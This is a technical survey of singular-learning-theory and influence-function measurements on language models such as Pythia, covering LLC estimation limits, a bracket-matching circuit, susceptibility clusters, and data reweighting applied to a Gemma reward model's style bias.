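Infinite-width theories often predict averages over random initial weights, and many tests of singular learning theory need networks trained on altered data. In both cases, researchers have to retrain the model, which takes little compute when the model is very small. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026), for example, tested predictions by retraining a 3-million-parameter language model on reweighted text.

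| Pythia model | A100-hours for one training run | For 25 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 510 | 12,750 |
| 410 million | 2,540 | 63,500 |
| 6.9 billion | 33,500 | 837,500 |
| 12 billion | 72,300 | 1.8 million |

The compute figures per run come from *Pythia*, and 25 is the number of networks in the mouse-and-cheese experiment. Limited compute can restrict experiments even at 1 billion parameters. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares four ways of ordering the training data in models of up to 410 million parameters, but only two at 1 billion. At a trillion parameters, even a second run would take millions of GPU-hours, so researchers usually have only one run of a frontier model and cannot tell which results are typical and which are particular to that run.

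### Mixture-of-experts routing

Derivatives describe what happens when parameters change slightly, and singular learning theory also assumes that the model's log-probabilities are analytic. With mixture-of-experts routing, derivatives can fail to describe the effect of a small change, and the log-probabilities are not analytic. In each expert layer, a router scores the experts and sends the token to those with the highest scores, so a tiny change in the weights can swap one expert for another and change the output abruptly.

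Suppose expert A outputs 1, expert B outputs 3, and the router picks whichever has the higher score. The output's slope with respect to the scores is zero whenever either expert is ahead. The gradient therefore doesn't reflect the jump from 1 to 3 when B overtakes A, although that jump may change the loss a lot.

Averaging over many tokens doesn't fix this. Different tokens switch at different points, so the average loss looks like a staircase with many small steps. It may rise steadily overall while the computed slope is zero almost everywhere, so a sampler that follows the gradient misses the rise. The two-gradient formula can instead overestimate curvature. If the gradient jumps between the two points, the formula divides that jump by 2ε, so the estimate grows as ε shrinks.

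One remedy is to keep each token assigned to the experts the trained model selected for it. The loss is then smooth if the rest of the network is, but the measurement leaves out changes in the model's behaviour that come from sending tokens to different experts.

Each expert also processes little of the data. An average expert in Kimi K3 handles 16/896, or 1.8%, of the tokens, which is about 1,170 tokens in a batch of 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens. The batch would have to be 56 times larger for an average expert to process as many tokens as a dense layer does with the original batch.

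### Low-precision arithmetic

Large training runs use numbers with few digits to save memory and time. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.0001. This is a problem for the two-gradient formula, which spreads a small step across all the parameters. In a 32-billion-parameter model, moving a distance of 0.1 in a random direction changes a typical weight by about 0.0000006. If the program stores the weights in bfloat16, rounding removes almost all of that change.

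Keeping the weights in a higher-precision format solves that, but the gradients still contain rounding errors. A smaller ε amplifies these errors, while a larger one lets the curvature vary between the two points. Granziol and Juarev estimate that the best choice of ε gives a typical error of about 10^(−5) in 32-bit arithmetic and 10^(−2) in bfloat16. The bfloat16 error may be small enough for measuring the largest eigenvalues, but it makes nearly flat directions hard to distinguish from exactly flat ones. Much of the argument about singular learning theory depends on that distinction. Ji and colleagues used 64-bit arithmetic, and their spectra extended down to about 10^(−9).

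Converting a released model to 64 bits is simple, but each copy of a trillion weights then takes 8 terabytes. Some developers instead train models to run with weights rounded to 4 bits, which allows only 16 values before scaling. The output of such a model stays constant as the unrounded weights change between rounding points, and jumps when a weight crosses one. A smooth version of the network has useful derivatives but differs somewhat from the model people use.

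### Access to weights, checkpoints and data

All these methods need gradients with respect to the weights, and outsiders cannot compute those from a closed model's outputs. Only the developer, or someone it gives access to the weights, can measure the Hessian or LLC of such a model.

Most open-weight releases include only the finished weights, so researchers can measure the final model but can't track how it changed during training. Pythia is useful because EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints for each model along with the training data. More recent projects have released checkpoints for larger models, though these are still far below a trillion parameters. In 2025 the research institute Ai2 released checkpoints and data for OLMo 3, which has up to 32 billion parameters. The Swiss project Apertus released checkpoints for a model with 70 billion parameters, and the means to rebuild its training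 data.

Public training records can also have faults. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) leaves out Pythia-2.8B because its checkpoints might not match the published data order. Urdshals and colleagues stopped their analysis at step 90,000 of 143,000 because the original training runs seemed unstable after that.

If the training data are secret, researchers have to measure the loss on other text, and the trained weights may not be at a minimum of that loss. With the Pythia settings, a direction of curvature 100 adds 0.45 to the estimated local learning coefficient (LLC) when the weights are at the minimum, but subtracts 0.14 if the other text moves the minimum by 0.02 along that direction. Ji and colleagues avoided negative values by using a divergence in place of the loss, but the result still depends on which text researchers choose.

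## Singular-learning measurements on released language models

No formula gives the local learning coefficient (LLC) of a transformer, so researchers who estimate it in released language models compare their estimates with other measurements. They have rounded a model's weights to see how much precision it needs, and removed parts of a network to see which predictions change.

### Compressing the Pythia models

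A solution with a low LLC fills a large volume of parameter space, so its weights should tolerate rough rounding. Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters by quantizing them, which means moving every weight to the nearest point of an evenly spaced grid. If the grid runs from −0.05 to 0.05 in steps of 0.01, a weight of 0.0234 becomes 0.02 and a weight of 0.08 becomes 0.05. They assign this grid n_q = 12 and count log₂ n_q, or about 3.6, bits per weight.

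For each grid size, they chose the range with the lowest loss. They then looked for the coarsest grid that raised the loss by at most 0.5. An increase of 0.5 multiplies the probability of a typical correct token by about 0.61. A high value of this critical n_q means the model is hard to compress.

Within each model, checkpoints with higher estimated LLCs had a higher critical n_q. Straight lines accounted for at least 98% of the variation among the fitted checkpoints (R² ≥ 0.98). The study covers only steps 2,000 to 90,000, and for Pythia-14M and Pythia-70M it drops step 90,000, where the quantization procedure failed. The fits also exclude some of the remaining checkpoints, which the plots show as faint points. If the curve bends at those checkpoints, a high R² for the rest is unsurprising.

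Two quantities that both rise over time can also easily give a high R². For example, a straight line fitted to the square root of the step number at nine checkpoints, from step 10,000 to step 90,000, has an R² of 0.98. The estimated LLC and the critical n_q both rise during training, and Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting the critical n_q against the training step gives similar curves. The fits therefore don't establish that the LLC predicts compressibility better than the step number does. A harder test would compare models at the same step whose solutions differ in complexity, for example because they trained with different learning rates.

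Other ways of compressing the models gave less regular results:

- Keeping only the strongest components of selected weight matrices also became harder as the LLC rose. For Pythia-6.9B, however, the critical amount of compression levelled off late in training while the estimated LLC kept rising.
- Adding random noise in proportion to each weight gave the expected pattern, with high-LLC checkpoints tolerating less noise.
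- Adding noise of the same size to every weight gave a more complicated pattern, which the study attributes to changes in the size of the weights during training.
- Removing attention heads at random and retraining gave curves too jagged to compare with the LLC.

Adding equal noise to every weight is the closest of these tests to what the estimator does, because the estimator's spring also treats all weights alike. This test fits less well than quantization, which weakens the comparison. The linear fits also depend on how the quantization grid is chosen. When the largest weight set the grid's range, the critical n_q still rose with the LLC, but the fits were worse.

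### The bits-per-weight formula

Urdshals and colleagues also give an argument for why the relationship should be linear. With d parameters and grid spacing h, the settings that round to one grid point fill a cell whose volume is proportional to h^d. The region where the loss rises by at most ε has a volume of roughly ε^λ, where λ is the LLC. Setting the two volumes equal gives

bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε).

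At a tolerance of 0.5, the logarithm is 1, so the formula gives λ/d bits. The estimated LLCs were "on the order of hundreds" for every model size. The table shows the formula's result for three such values, along with the average rise in loss that each implies (the estimate divided by the inverse temperature, nβ = 30).

| Estimated LLC | Bits per weight, 14 million parameters | Bits per weight, 6.9 billion parameters | Average rise in loss |
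|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000007 | 0.000000014 | 3.3 |
| 300 | 0.00002 | 0.00000004 | 10 |
| 900 | 0.00006 | 0.00000013 | 30 |

A grid needs n_q of at least 4, or 2 bits per weight, to include any value besides zero. For Pythia-6.9B with an LLC of 300, the formula gives 300 bits for the entire model, enough to store about 38 characters of text. Two bits per weight would be about 46 million times that total.

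A larger LLC could not close the gap, because the LLC is at most half the number of parameters, which limits the formula to half a bit per weight at this tolerance. The gap is partly due to using the formula at ε = 0.5, which is not small. The formula keeps only the leading term for small ε and drops a constant that could add several bits per weight.

A fixed constant would raise the whole line without changing its slope, and the slope is also far off. In Pythia-6.9B, the theory predicts that raising the LLC by 100 adds 0.000000014 bits per weight, but going from n_q = 30 to n_q = 32 adds 0.09. The theory also predicts a straight line for the number of bits, while the plots show one for n_q, although the two are hard to tell apart over a narrow range.

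Comparing volumes is also only a rough test of whether the rounded weights stay inside the low-loss region, as quantization requires. In the earlier example K(u, v) = (u + v)², with a tolerance of 0.0001, the low-loss region is a long strip on which u + v is at most 0.01 in size, and its LLC is 1/2. The volume rule allows a spacing of 0.1, so rounding can move u + v by as much as 0.1 and raise K to 0.01, a hundred times the tolerance. The strip's area comes mostly from its length, which doesn't help when rounding moves the weights across its width. Steep directions therefore limit rounding more than the volume suggests, and an LLC counts a direction of curvature 10 the same as one of curvature 10,000.

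### Why the estimates stay in the hundreds

At the estimator's settings (localization strength 300 and inverse temperature 30), the quadratic formula counts a direction in full only if its curvature is well above 10. An estimate of 300 could come from 600 such directions or from 6,600 directions of curvature 1. Either way, nearly all of Pythia-6.9B's 6.9 billion directions contribute almost nothing. The formula leaves out preconditioning (the sampler's rescaling of each parameter's step) and assumes that the sampling chains run long enough to converge.

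The inverse temperature also limits the estimate more directly. The estimate is 30 times the average rise in loss per token, so an estimate of 300 means the sampled models' loss was on average 10 higher than the trained model's. A model that gives all 50,304 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary the same probability has a loss of 10.8. If the trained model's loss is 2, sampled models that do only as well as this uniform guessing would give an estimate of about 265, whether the network has 14 million parameters or 6.9 billion. A sampled model can do worse than uniform guessing if it is confidently wrong, so 265 isn't a strict maximum, but an estimate of a million would need an average rise in loss of more than 33,000 per token.

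This would explain why models of such different sizes all have estimates in the hundreds. The quadratic formula is also only a rough guide here, because when the loss has risen this far, the weights have probably left the region around the solution where the loss is roughly quadratic. In the deep linear benchmark the inverse temperature was about 72,000, so the same rise in loss would give an estimate 2,400 times as large.

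Urdshals and colleagues list the values in the hundreds, which they call unrealistic for large networks, among the "serious problems" with current practice. They also list gaps in the theory of SGLD and the effect of temperature. When they compare checkpoints of one model, they assume that such errors affect every checkpoint alike. They regard the compression results as an independent check that the estimates carry information about complexity.

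The study answers the first of the three questions about scale, since it computed the estimate at 6.9 billion parameters. The second question is whether the estimate is correct, and the study's own formula gives reason to doubt the absolute values. The trend over training might still be informative, but it can have many causes if it simply follows the training step.

### A bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B

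To find out what a geometric measurement responds to, researchers need to know independently which parts of the network do a given task. Ji and colleagues identified these parts for bracket matching in Pythia-1B. Given a string such as "( [ ] (", the model has to predict which closing bracket fits the most recent unmatched opening one. An algorithm can solve this task exactly by keeping a stack of open brackets and reading the top one.

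Pythia-1B has only partly learned the task. With four types of bracket, when a closing bracket came next, the model's top prediction was correct 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually legal too. When only the four closing brackets were compared, it ranked the correct one first 86% of the time.

The model has 144 components, 128 attention heads and 16 feed-forward blocks. Ji and colleagues removed each one in turn by setting its output to zero, then restored components to a stripped-down model until most of its ability to tell brackets apart came back. With further tests they assigned 26 components to a five-stage circuit:

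1. The feed-forward block and all eight heads of the first layer encode the current bracket.
2. The next five feed-forward blocks and three heads update the record of open brackets.
3. Five later heads read the type of bracket needed.
4. One feed-forward block turns that type into a closing bracket.
5. The last three feed-forward blocks shape the final prediction.

They then deleted the part of the components' output that carried the record of open brackets. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while deleting random parts of the same size left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. This is good evidence that the model uses the record, at least on artificial strings of brackets.

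### How far the sampler moves the weights

The LLC describes parameter settings very close to the trained ones, so the sampled models should behave almost like the trained model. Ji and colleagues defined a region in which predictions are nearly unchanged. Among other limits, the loss may change by at most 0.1 and accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. They ran SGLD on five components and the whole model at four checkpoints, with two chains each, and recorded where each chain ended.

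| Settings | Localization strength | Typical movement, relative to the size of the weights | Chains ending inside the region | Whole-model loss (1.38 before sampling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings of their main SGLD sweep | 0.012 to 0.1 | 4.8 times | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| Standard settings, small steps | 100 | 3.0 times | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| Standard settings, large steps | 100 | 6.9 times | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
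| Very strong localization | 1,000,000 | 0.08 times | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

With the main sweep's settings, removing the loss gradient raised the final loss from 10.56 to 11.59. Random noise caused most of the chains' movement, and the loss had little influence on where they went.

The loss of 0.81 is lower than the trained model's because the gradient steps fine-tuned the network on the small batch of bracket strings. As a result, most estimates at the standard settings were negative, even though an LLC cannot be negative.

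The localization strength has to be around 700,000 to hold each weight within about 5% of its typical size. At that strength, the localization term overwhelms the loss, and the sampler returns draws from the normal distribution that the term alone would produce. Ji and colleagues therefore drew samples separately and kept only those inside the region.

These chains used plain SGLD, so the result doesn't transfer directly to the compression study, which used preconditioning and a localization strength of 300. A rough calculation still suggests a similar result. At that strength, a weight that doesn't affect the loss can move by about 1/√300, or 0.058, once the chain has settled, while the figures for Pythia-1B imply that a typical weight is about 0.024. Preconditioning should not change the distribution that a correct sampler settles into, although a short chain may stop before it gets there.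 Weights that move by twice their size would also fit the large rises in loss that estimates in the hundreds require.

### What the estimates respond to

If the sampled models always have about the same loss, the estimate is roughly nβ times the difference between a constant and the trained model's loss, so it rises during training simply because the model improves. Ji and colleagues saw something close to this in their main SGLD sweep, where the estimate for the whole model had a correlation of 0.99 with the negative of the trained loss over all 154 checkpoints. From step 2,000 onwards, however, assuming a constant loss for the sampled models accounted for only 18% of the variation in the estimate on the two-bracket version of the task and 49% on the four-bracket version. The compression study also begins at step 2,000, so improving loss is unlikely to be the whole explanation there.

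The SGLD estimates for individual components correlated with how accurately a linear readout could recover the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket. The median correlation was 0.46 after adjusting for loss, weight size and training step, but 0.02 for changes between neighbouring checkpoints. An estimate can thus track an ability's improvement over a long stretch of training without showing when the improvement happened.

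The two groups therefore interpret similar numbers differently. Urdshals and colleagues hold that a high temperature gives a coarse view of the loss landscape that still measures complexity. Ji and colleagues treat their SGLD results as responses to large disturbances, which depend on how the loss grows beyond the bowl around the solution. In their data, that growth mostly follows a trend shared across the model and doesn't indicate what a particular component does. Measuring how far the preconditioned chains travel at the compression study's settings would help decide between the two interpretations.

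### Curvature and causal effects

Ji and colleagues could measure curvature reliably inside the region where predictions are preserved. Two independent estimation methods agreed, and the measured loss closely matched the quadratic approximation for small movements. The researchers compared the Fisher trace (the sum of the curvatures over all directions) with a component's causal effect (how much the predictions change when the component is removed).

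Changes in the two between neighbouring checkpoints had a median rank correlation of 0.51, after adjusting for changes in loss, weight size and training step. The correlation was positive for 97% of components. It was almost as high for the 118 components outside the circuit (0.49) as for the 26 inside it (0.56).

Most of this agreement comes from a trend across the model. Replacing a component's own causal effect with the median effect over all components hardly changed the correlation.

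| Geometric quantity | Correlation with the component's own causal effect | Correlation with the median causal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Effect of slightly scaling the component's output | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The quantity in the last row is specific to each component, but it is close to the causal effect by construction, because removing a component means scaling its output to zero. Accounting for this quantity left almost no relationship between the Fisher trace and causal effect.

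The count of constrained directions is the closest of the three to an LLC. It tracks causal effects reasonably well for components outside the circuit (0.47) but barely at all for those inside it (0.09). Ji and colleagues attribute this to its being a count, whereas the Fisher trace is a sum. Suppose a component has one direction whose curvature rises from 1 to 100 as the model comes to rely on it. The Fisher trace rises a hundredfold, but a count that already included the direction stays the same. If this holds more widely, an LLC could stay the same while a mechanism that has already formed gets stronger.

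Adding up measurements of individual components can also be misleading. The eight heads of the first layer can partly replace one another, so removing all of them together does much more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one separately. Changes in the sum of their Fisher traces correlated at 0.71 with changes in the summed effects of separate removal, but at only 0.03 with changes in the effect of removing all eight together.

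At the final checkpoint, LLC estimates for the 144 components had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the components' causal effects on artificial bracket strings, but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. The natural sample had only 177 positions, compared with 5,493 artificial ones, and nobody had identified the circuit on natural text. The estimates also depended on the choice of coordinates, which a true LLC would not. Disturbing every weight by the same absolute amount, at a different overall scale, raised the two correlations to 0.86 and 0.56. These estimates ranked components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did (0.997), so at this temperature they added little information beyond ordinary curvature.

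The circuit study is the most direct evidence on whether the measurements are accurate. At a billion parameters, local curvature can be measured well, but plain SGLD with standard settings does not measure the LLC. The study covers only one model and one artificial task, so it doesn't test whether a conclusion still holds in a larger model.

### Timaeus's claim about scaling

In its review of 2024, Timaeus described its work on billion-parameter models as "eliminating our main concerns around tractability". Its rule of thumb was that anyone who can train a model can also sample from the posterior around it. If tractability means being able to run the computation, the later studies support the claim for models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

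Timaeus had also worried that large models would need far more samples, and called it "a remarkable empirical fact" that a few hundred were often enough for consistent results. This may be because random noise moves every sample almost the same distance from the solution when a model has many weights. If the noise moves each weight independently, the total squared distance varies between samples by only about 0.14% for a million weights and about 0.002% for 6.9 billion. The loss may then be similar at every sample, so a large model could give consistent results from few samples even when they are all too far from the solution to give a good estimate.

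The Pythia-1B results make this a practical concern. In runs with standard settings, nearly tripling the inverse temperature did not change the distance moved, because the noise determined it. When Timaeus made its claim, it was therefore still an open question whether the estimates were right.

### Susceptibility clusters in Pythia models

Some uses of the sampler don't require correct absolute values. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) grouped pieces of text by how a model's attention heads respond to them. It measured the response by susceptibility, which is how much an average over the localized posterior changes when a given token in a given context gets slightly more weight in the training data.

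They don't have to retrain the model to measure this. Let φ be a number that describes one head in each sampled model, and let ℓ be the loss on the chosen token. Giving the token extra weight δ changes the loss from L to L + δ(ℓ − L). The average of φ over the posterior then changes at a rate proportional to

−covariance of φ and (ℓ − L).

Suppose φ is 1 in half the samples and 3 in the other half, while ℓ − L is 0.2 in the first half and −0.2 in the second. The covariance is −0.2, so the susceptibility is 0.2. Giving the token more weight would shift probability towards the samples where φ is 3, because they predict it better. Repeating the calculation for every head gives a list of susceptibilities for each token in its context.

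Gordon and colleagues computed such lists in Pythia-14M for 780,000 pieces of text. They connected each piece to those with the most similar lists, searched for groups with few outside connections, and found 510 such clusters. An opening parenthesis after a function name fell into a different cluster from one that starts an option such as "(a)". Different variable names after a multiplication sign fell into the same cluster. In most of a random sample of 30 clusters, more than 90% of the text fitted a single description.

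The clusters were compared with features found by sparse autoencoders, a separate method that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (51%) matched a feature found in Pythia-70M. The match rate may have been lowered because the features came from a different model and because each piece of text belongs to only one cluster but can activate several features. The agreement suggests that the sampler picks up real patterns, but does not show that its posterior is accurate.

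This study also addresses the third question, whether a conclusion from a small model holds in larger ones. Gordon and colleagues took the clusters from Pythia-14M and computed the susceptibilities of the same text in models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They measured each cluster's conductance, roughly the share of its connections that lead outside the cluster. Random groups have a conductance of about 1, and the original clusters stayed well below that in every larger model. Text that clusters together in Pythia-14M therefore tends to stay together in models up to 100 times its size.

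Some of that persistence may have a simple explanation. In seven of the twelve examples that introduce the clusters, every piece of text ends in the same token, and a larger model might respond to that token in a similar way. But if the larger models no longer separated the two uses of an opening parenthesis, the conductance of those clusters should have risen.

When Gordon and colleagues ran a new search for clusters in the larger models, they found only 241 to 358, fewer than one might expect from more capable models. They suggest that sampling is harder with more parameters, that distances are noisier with more heads, and that larger models respond to more patterns at once, which blurs the groups. The first two would be measurement problems, while the third would be a real change in how larger models organize what they learn. The cluster counts alone cannot distinguish these explanations,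 but repeating the search in the same model with longer chains would show how much of the drop comes from sampling.

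## Predictions tested by retraining

Researchers computed the susceptibility clusters in Pythia without retraining any model. But a susceptibility is also a prediction of what would change if a training example counted for more, and retraining the model can test that prediction. The test doesn't require the true local learning coefficient (LLC), so a sampler with poor absolute accuracy can still pass if it ranks the training examples correctly.

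### Why a susceptibility is a covariance

Let φ again be a number that depends on the parameters, such as the loss on a test question, and ℓ the loss on one training example. Giving that example a small share h of the training data changes the average loss L by hΔ, where Δ = ℓ − L. In the localized posterior, this multiplies the weight of each parameter setting by exp(−thΔ), where t is again nβ. For small h the factor is about 1 − thΔ, so the new average of φ is

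[avg(φ) − th · avg(φΔ)] / [1 − th · avg(Δ)] ≈ avg(φ) − th · [avg(φΔ) − avg(φ) · avg(Δ)].

The last square bracket is the covariance of φ and Δ. Dividing the change by h and, by convention, by t gives

susceptibility = −covariance of φ and Δ.

One set of samples is therefore enough to predict the effect of reweighting any training example. The derivation doesn't involve the LLC and applies equally to non-singular models. But it describes how the posterior responds to reweighting, while retraining uses gradient descent.

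### Classical influence functions

Statisticians have used a different formula for the same question since the 1970s. Suppose the average loss has curvature m along some direction, the training example's loss has slope b there, and the test loss has slope a. Giving the example extra weight δ moves the minimum by −δb/m, so the test loss changes by

−δ · ab/m.

With a and b both 1, the change is −0.1δ at a curvature of 10 and −1,000δ at a curvature of 0.001. At zero curvature, the formula divides by zero. For a whole network, it requires the inverse of the Hessian, which doesn't exist if the curvature is zero in any direction. The usual remedy, called damping, adds a constant to every curvature.

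Inverting the Hessian of a large network also takes far too much computation, so researchers approximate it. EK-FAC, one such method, treats each layer separately and estimates its curvature from two much smaller matrices. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used it to compute influence functions for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest of these is several times the size of any model on which researchers have since published singular-learning measurements.

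*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two later methods. ASTRA improves on EK-FAC's approximation by running hundreds of extra steps per query. TrackStar covers all 160 billion tokens of an 8-billion-parameter model's pretraining data, but it has to store compressed gradients for every training example, which can take 87 terabytes.

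Their own method, the Bayesian influence function, avoids the Hessian by using the covariance derived above, with the loss on a test example as φ. For a quadratic loss, the localized posterior's variance of 1/(tm + g) gives two losses with slopes a and b a covariance of ab/(tm + g), where g is the localization strength. The predicted change in the test loss is then

−δ · ab / (m + g/t).

This is the classical formula with damping g/t, so the two methods should largely agree when the sampler is accurate and the losses are close to linear over the distance it moves. If the losses aren't close to linear, the covariance also includes effects the classical formula leaves out.

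### Scores on a retraining benchmark

The standard test retrains a network on many random subsets of the data. For each subset, a method predicts the loss on test examples by adding up the influences of the training examples in it. The linear datamodelling score is the average rank correlation between predicted and actual losses, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for no correlation.

Kreer and colleagues ran this test on an image network with 2 million parameters, retraining it 100 times. The Bayesian method matched EK-FAC within the margin of error, doing slightly better with small training sets and slightly worse with large ones. Both did better than TRAK, which uses compressed gradients, and GradSim, which multiplies the gradients of two examples and ignores curvature. But when they repeated the whole experiment with new random seeds, all the scores rose or fell together substantially.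 They concluded that either the score is unreliable or influence functions generally fail to capture the true effect of individual examples.

The result was worse on a language model. They fine-tuned Pythia-14M on 100 random halves of a set of 4,096 Wikipedia sequences.

| Method | Score on Pythia-14M | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| GradSim | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| Bayesian influence function | 0.110 | 0.112 |

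The 0.110 was the best result from a wide search over sampler settings. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to poor sampling and expect better samplers to close it. For now, a method that ignores curvature predicts retraining better than the Bayesian method does on the only language model in the comparison.

The study's largest model was Pythia-2.8B, which was used for examples and timing but not retrained. The method linked "She" with its French translation "elle", and "3" with "three". With 400 training sequences and 18 queries, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC on the largest models, mainly because EK-FAC must first fit its curvature matrices.

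That advantage shrinks as the number of examples grows, because the Bayesian method has to compute the loss on every training and test example at every sample. The timing test used 2,000 samples and sequences of 150 tokens. With those settings, covering a million training sequences would mean processing 300 billion tokens, about as many as in Pythia's training run, although without the backward pass. Kreer and colleagues list the amount of computation and the sensitivity to the sampler's settings as the method's two main limitations.

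An example's influence can also depend on when the model encounters it. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer linear network to list the features of animals and plants. The example "dog" helped the network learn "sparrow" while the network was learning to separate animals from plants, but hindered it later, while the network was learning to separate mammals from birds. Retraining without "dog" showed a similar pattern. When they removed examples for only a short part of training, the loss changed most if they removed them at the predicted peak of influence. A score computed at the end of training can miss these changes in influence.

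### Reweighting data to steer training

Influence methods predict the effect of a change in the training data. Patterning, which Wang and Murfet introduced, starts with a desired effect and calculates the smallest reweighting of the data that would produce it if the response were linear.

Suppose the aim is to raise one test loss by 1 unit, and two training examples have susceptibilities of 3 and 1 for that loss. Raising their weights by 0.3 and 0.1 gives 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 1. Other combinations also give 1, but this one has the smallest sum of squared changes. With several losses and many examples, a matrix operation called the pseudo-inverse finds the corresponding solution.

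Wang and Murfet used this method to choose weights for individual tokens in a 3-million-parameter language model. Retraining with those token weights sped up or delayed the formation of the induction circuit, which continues patterns that have already appeared in the text. Lee and colleagues found that timing matters here too, since giving such patterns more weight just as the circuit began to form sped up its formation significantly more than doing so earlier.

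### A less biased reward model

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, applied the method to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train another model. It learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Reward models tend to give higher scores to long, heavily formatted answers, partly because the answer marked as better is more often the longer one.

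The benchmark RM-Bench measures this bias using 1,327 prompts, with right and wrong answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. On the easy split the right answer has the richer style, on the normal split both answers have the same style, and on the hard split the wrong answer has the richer style. A model that relies on style does well on the easy split and badly on the hard one.

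The experiment had four steps:

1. Train a reward model, starting from Gemma 2 9B Instruct, on 74,508 preference pairs from the public Skywork dataset.
2. Sample from the localized posterior around it, and estimate how reweighting each pair would change the loss on each of the three splits.
3. Set a target of +2 for the easy loss, −1 for the normal loss and −2 for the hard loss, and calculate a weight for every pair.
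4. Train a new reward model on the reweighted pairs, again starting from Gemma 2 9B Instruct.

About 5% of the weights came out negative. For those pairs, Wang and colleagues swapped the better and worse answers.

Over five training runs, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the hard split and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the easy split. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, at 66.4% compared with 66.9%. The new model relied less on style, but it was no better at recognizing right answers when style was not a clue, since its accuracy on the normal split fell by 1.5 percentage points.

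The effect varied widely between subjects. On chat prompts, accuracy on the hard split rose by 36 points and the gap between the easy and hard splits disappeared, while almost nothing changed on programming prompts.

The worst side effect was on prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. The correct response is to help rather than refuse. Accuracy on the easy version of these prompts fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

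Wang and colleagues traced most of this fall to 2,112 training pairs in which the worse answer was a refusal and the better one was at least twice as long. The method had given these pairs an average weight of only 0.27 and swapped the answers in 27% of them. When they reset all 2,112 weights to 1 and retrained, the fall shrank to 13.3 points, while the overall gain on the hard split remained. This is a more specific test than the main result, because they identified a small group of examples as the cause and confirmed this by retraining.

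A finer target, with separate losses for five kinds of prompt, almost eliminated the safety problem, leaving a fall of 1.7 points, but it gained less on the hard split (10.2 points). It also reduced accuracy on a second benchmark, RewardBench 2, by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler target.

### How much the Gemma result tests

Wang and colleagues took both the losses they tried to change and the accuracies they used to measure success from RM-Bench. They also tried several targets and strengths for the reweighting and chose among them by comparing results, including those on RewardBench 2. Neither benchmark is therefore an independent test, and the size of the gain is partly due to this tuning.

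The reweighting was also far too strong for the linear formula to be accurate. Taken literally, the formula predicts that the hard loss would fall by about 2, an amount comparable to the loss itself. Wang and colleagues say that linear response gives only the direction of the change, and that its usefulness at this strength is an empirical finding. The experiment therefore confirms that the losses moved in roughly the intended directions, but it doesn't test the predicted amounts.

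The method might work simply by penalizing length. The weights favour pairs whose better answer is shorter, but the correlation is modest, at −0.23. When Wang and colleagues based the weights only on length, hard accuracy rose by 30.0 points, but easy accuracy fell by 41.3 and the RewardBench 2 score fell by 9.4. This crude length rule did worse than the method, but they acknowledge that a better-tuned one might do well.

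SteerRM suppresses formatting features inside a finished reward model, and it raised scores on the hard split by up to 13.2 points in other models. It needs no retraining, whereas estimating the susceptibilities for Gemma took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 GPUs. Patterning's practical advantage is that it weights individual training pairs, which made it possible to trace the safety problem to its source.

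### Reusing the weights in other models

The computation needed to find a set of weights matters less if the same weights work for several models. Wang and colleagues trained three other reward models with the weights from Gemma 2 9B, without computing new susceptibilities. The table gives the changes in percentage points for the simpler target.

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | RewardBench 2 |
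|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (source of the weights) | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.7 | −1.3 | +16.0 | −1.0 | −3.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −16.0 | −1.3 | +13.6 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.1 | −0.3 | +2.8 | +0.1 | −0.6 |

In this experiment, the gain depended more on model family than on size. The weights worked about as well in a Gemma model three times as large as the original. In Llama 3.1 8B, which is close to the original in size, the gain on the hard split was only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. Results were similar for the finer target, with gains of 8.3 points for Gemma 2 2B, 6.7 for Gemma 2 27B and 1.9 for Llama.

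Wang and colleagues take the transfer within the Gemma family as a sign that the weights reflect something about the data. If that were the whole explanation, Llama should have responded more strongly, because it started with a similar bias. Llama's learning rate was five times that of Gemma 2 9B, so the training settings may also have affected the results.

The 27-billion-parameter result is among the best evidence that a conclusion from a smaller model can hold in a larger one. But the larger model was only three times the size of the smaller one, and the result concerns a bias that both models already had. A trillion-parameter model would be 37 times the size of the 27-billion-parameter model.

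### Data influence in small and large models

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested transfer more broadly, without singular learning theory. They trained language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten different training sets, such as text from a single source or text selected by an algorithm. They checked whether the training sets that gave a small model a low loss on a given test also did so for the largest model.

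The losses of a 57-million-parameter model correlated strongly with those of a 760-million-parameter model on most tests, although the small model used 175 times less compute. On some tests, the correlation was high even when the small model's answers were no better than random guessing. A small model can therefore be useful for comparing training data even before it has learned the skill being tested.

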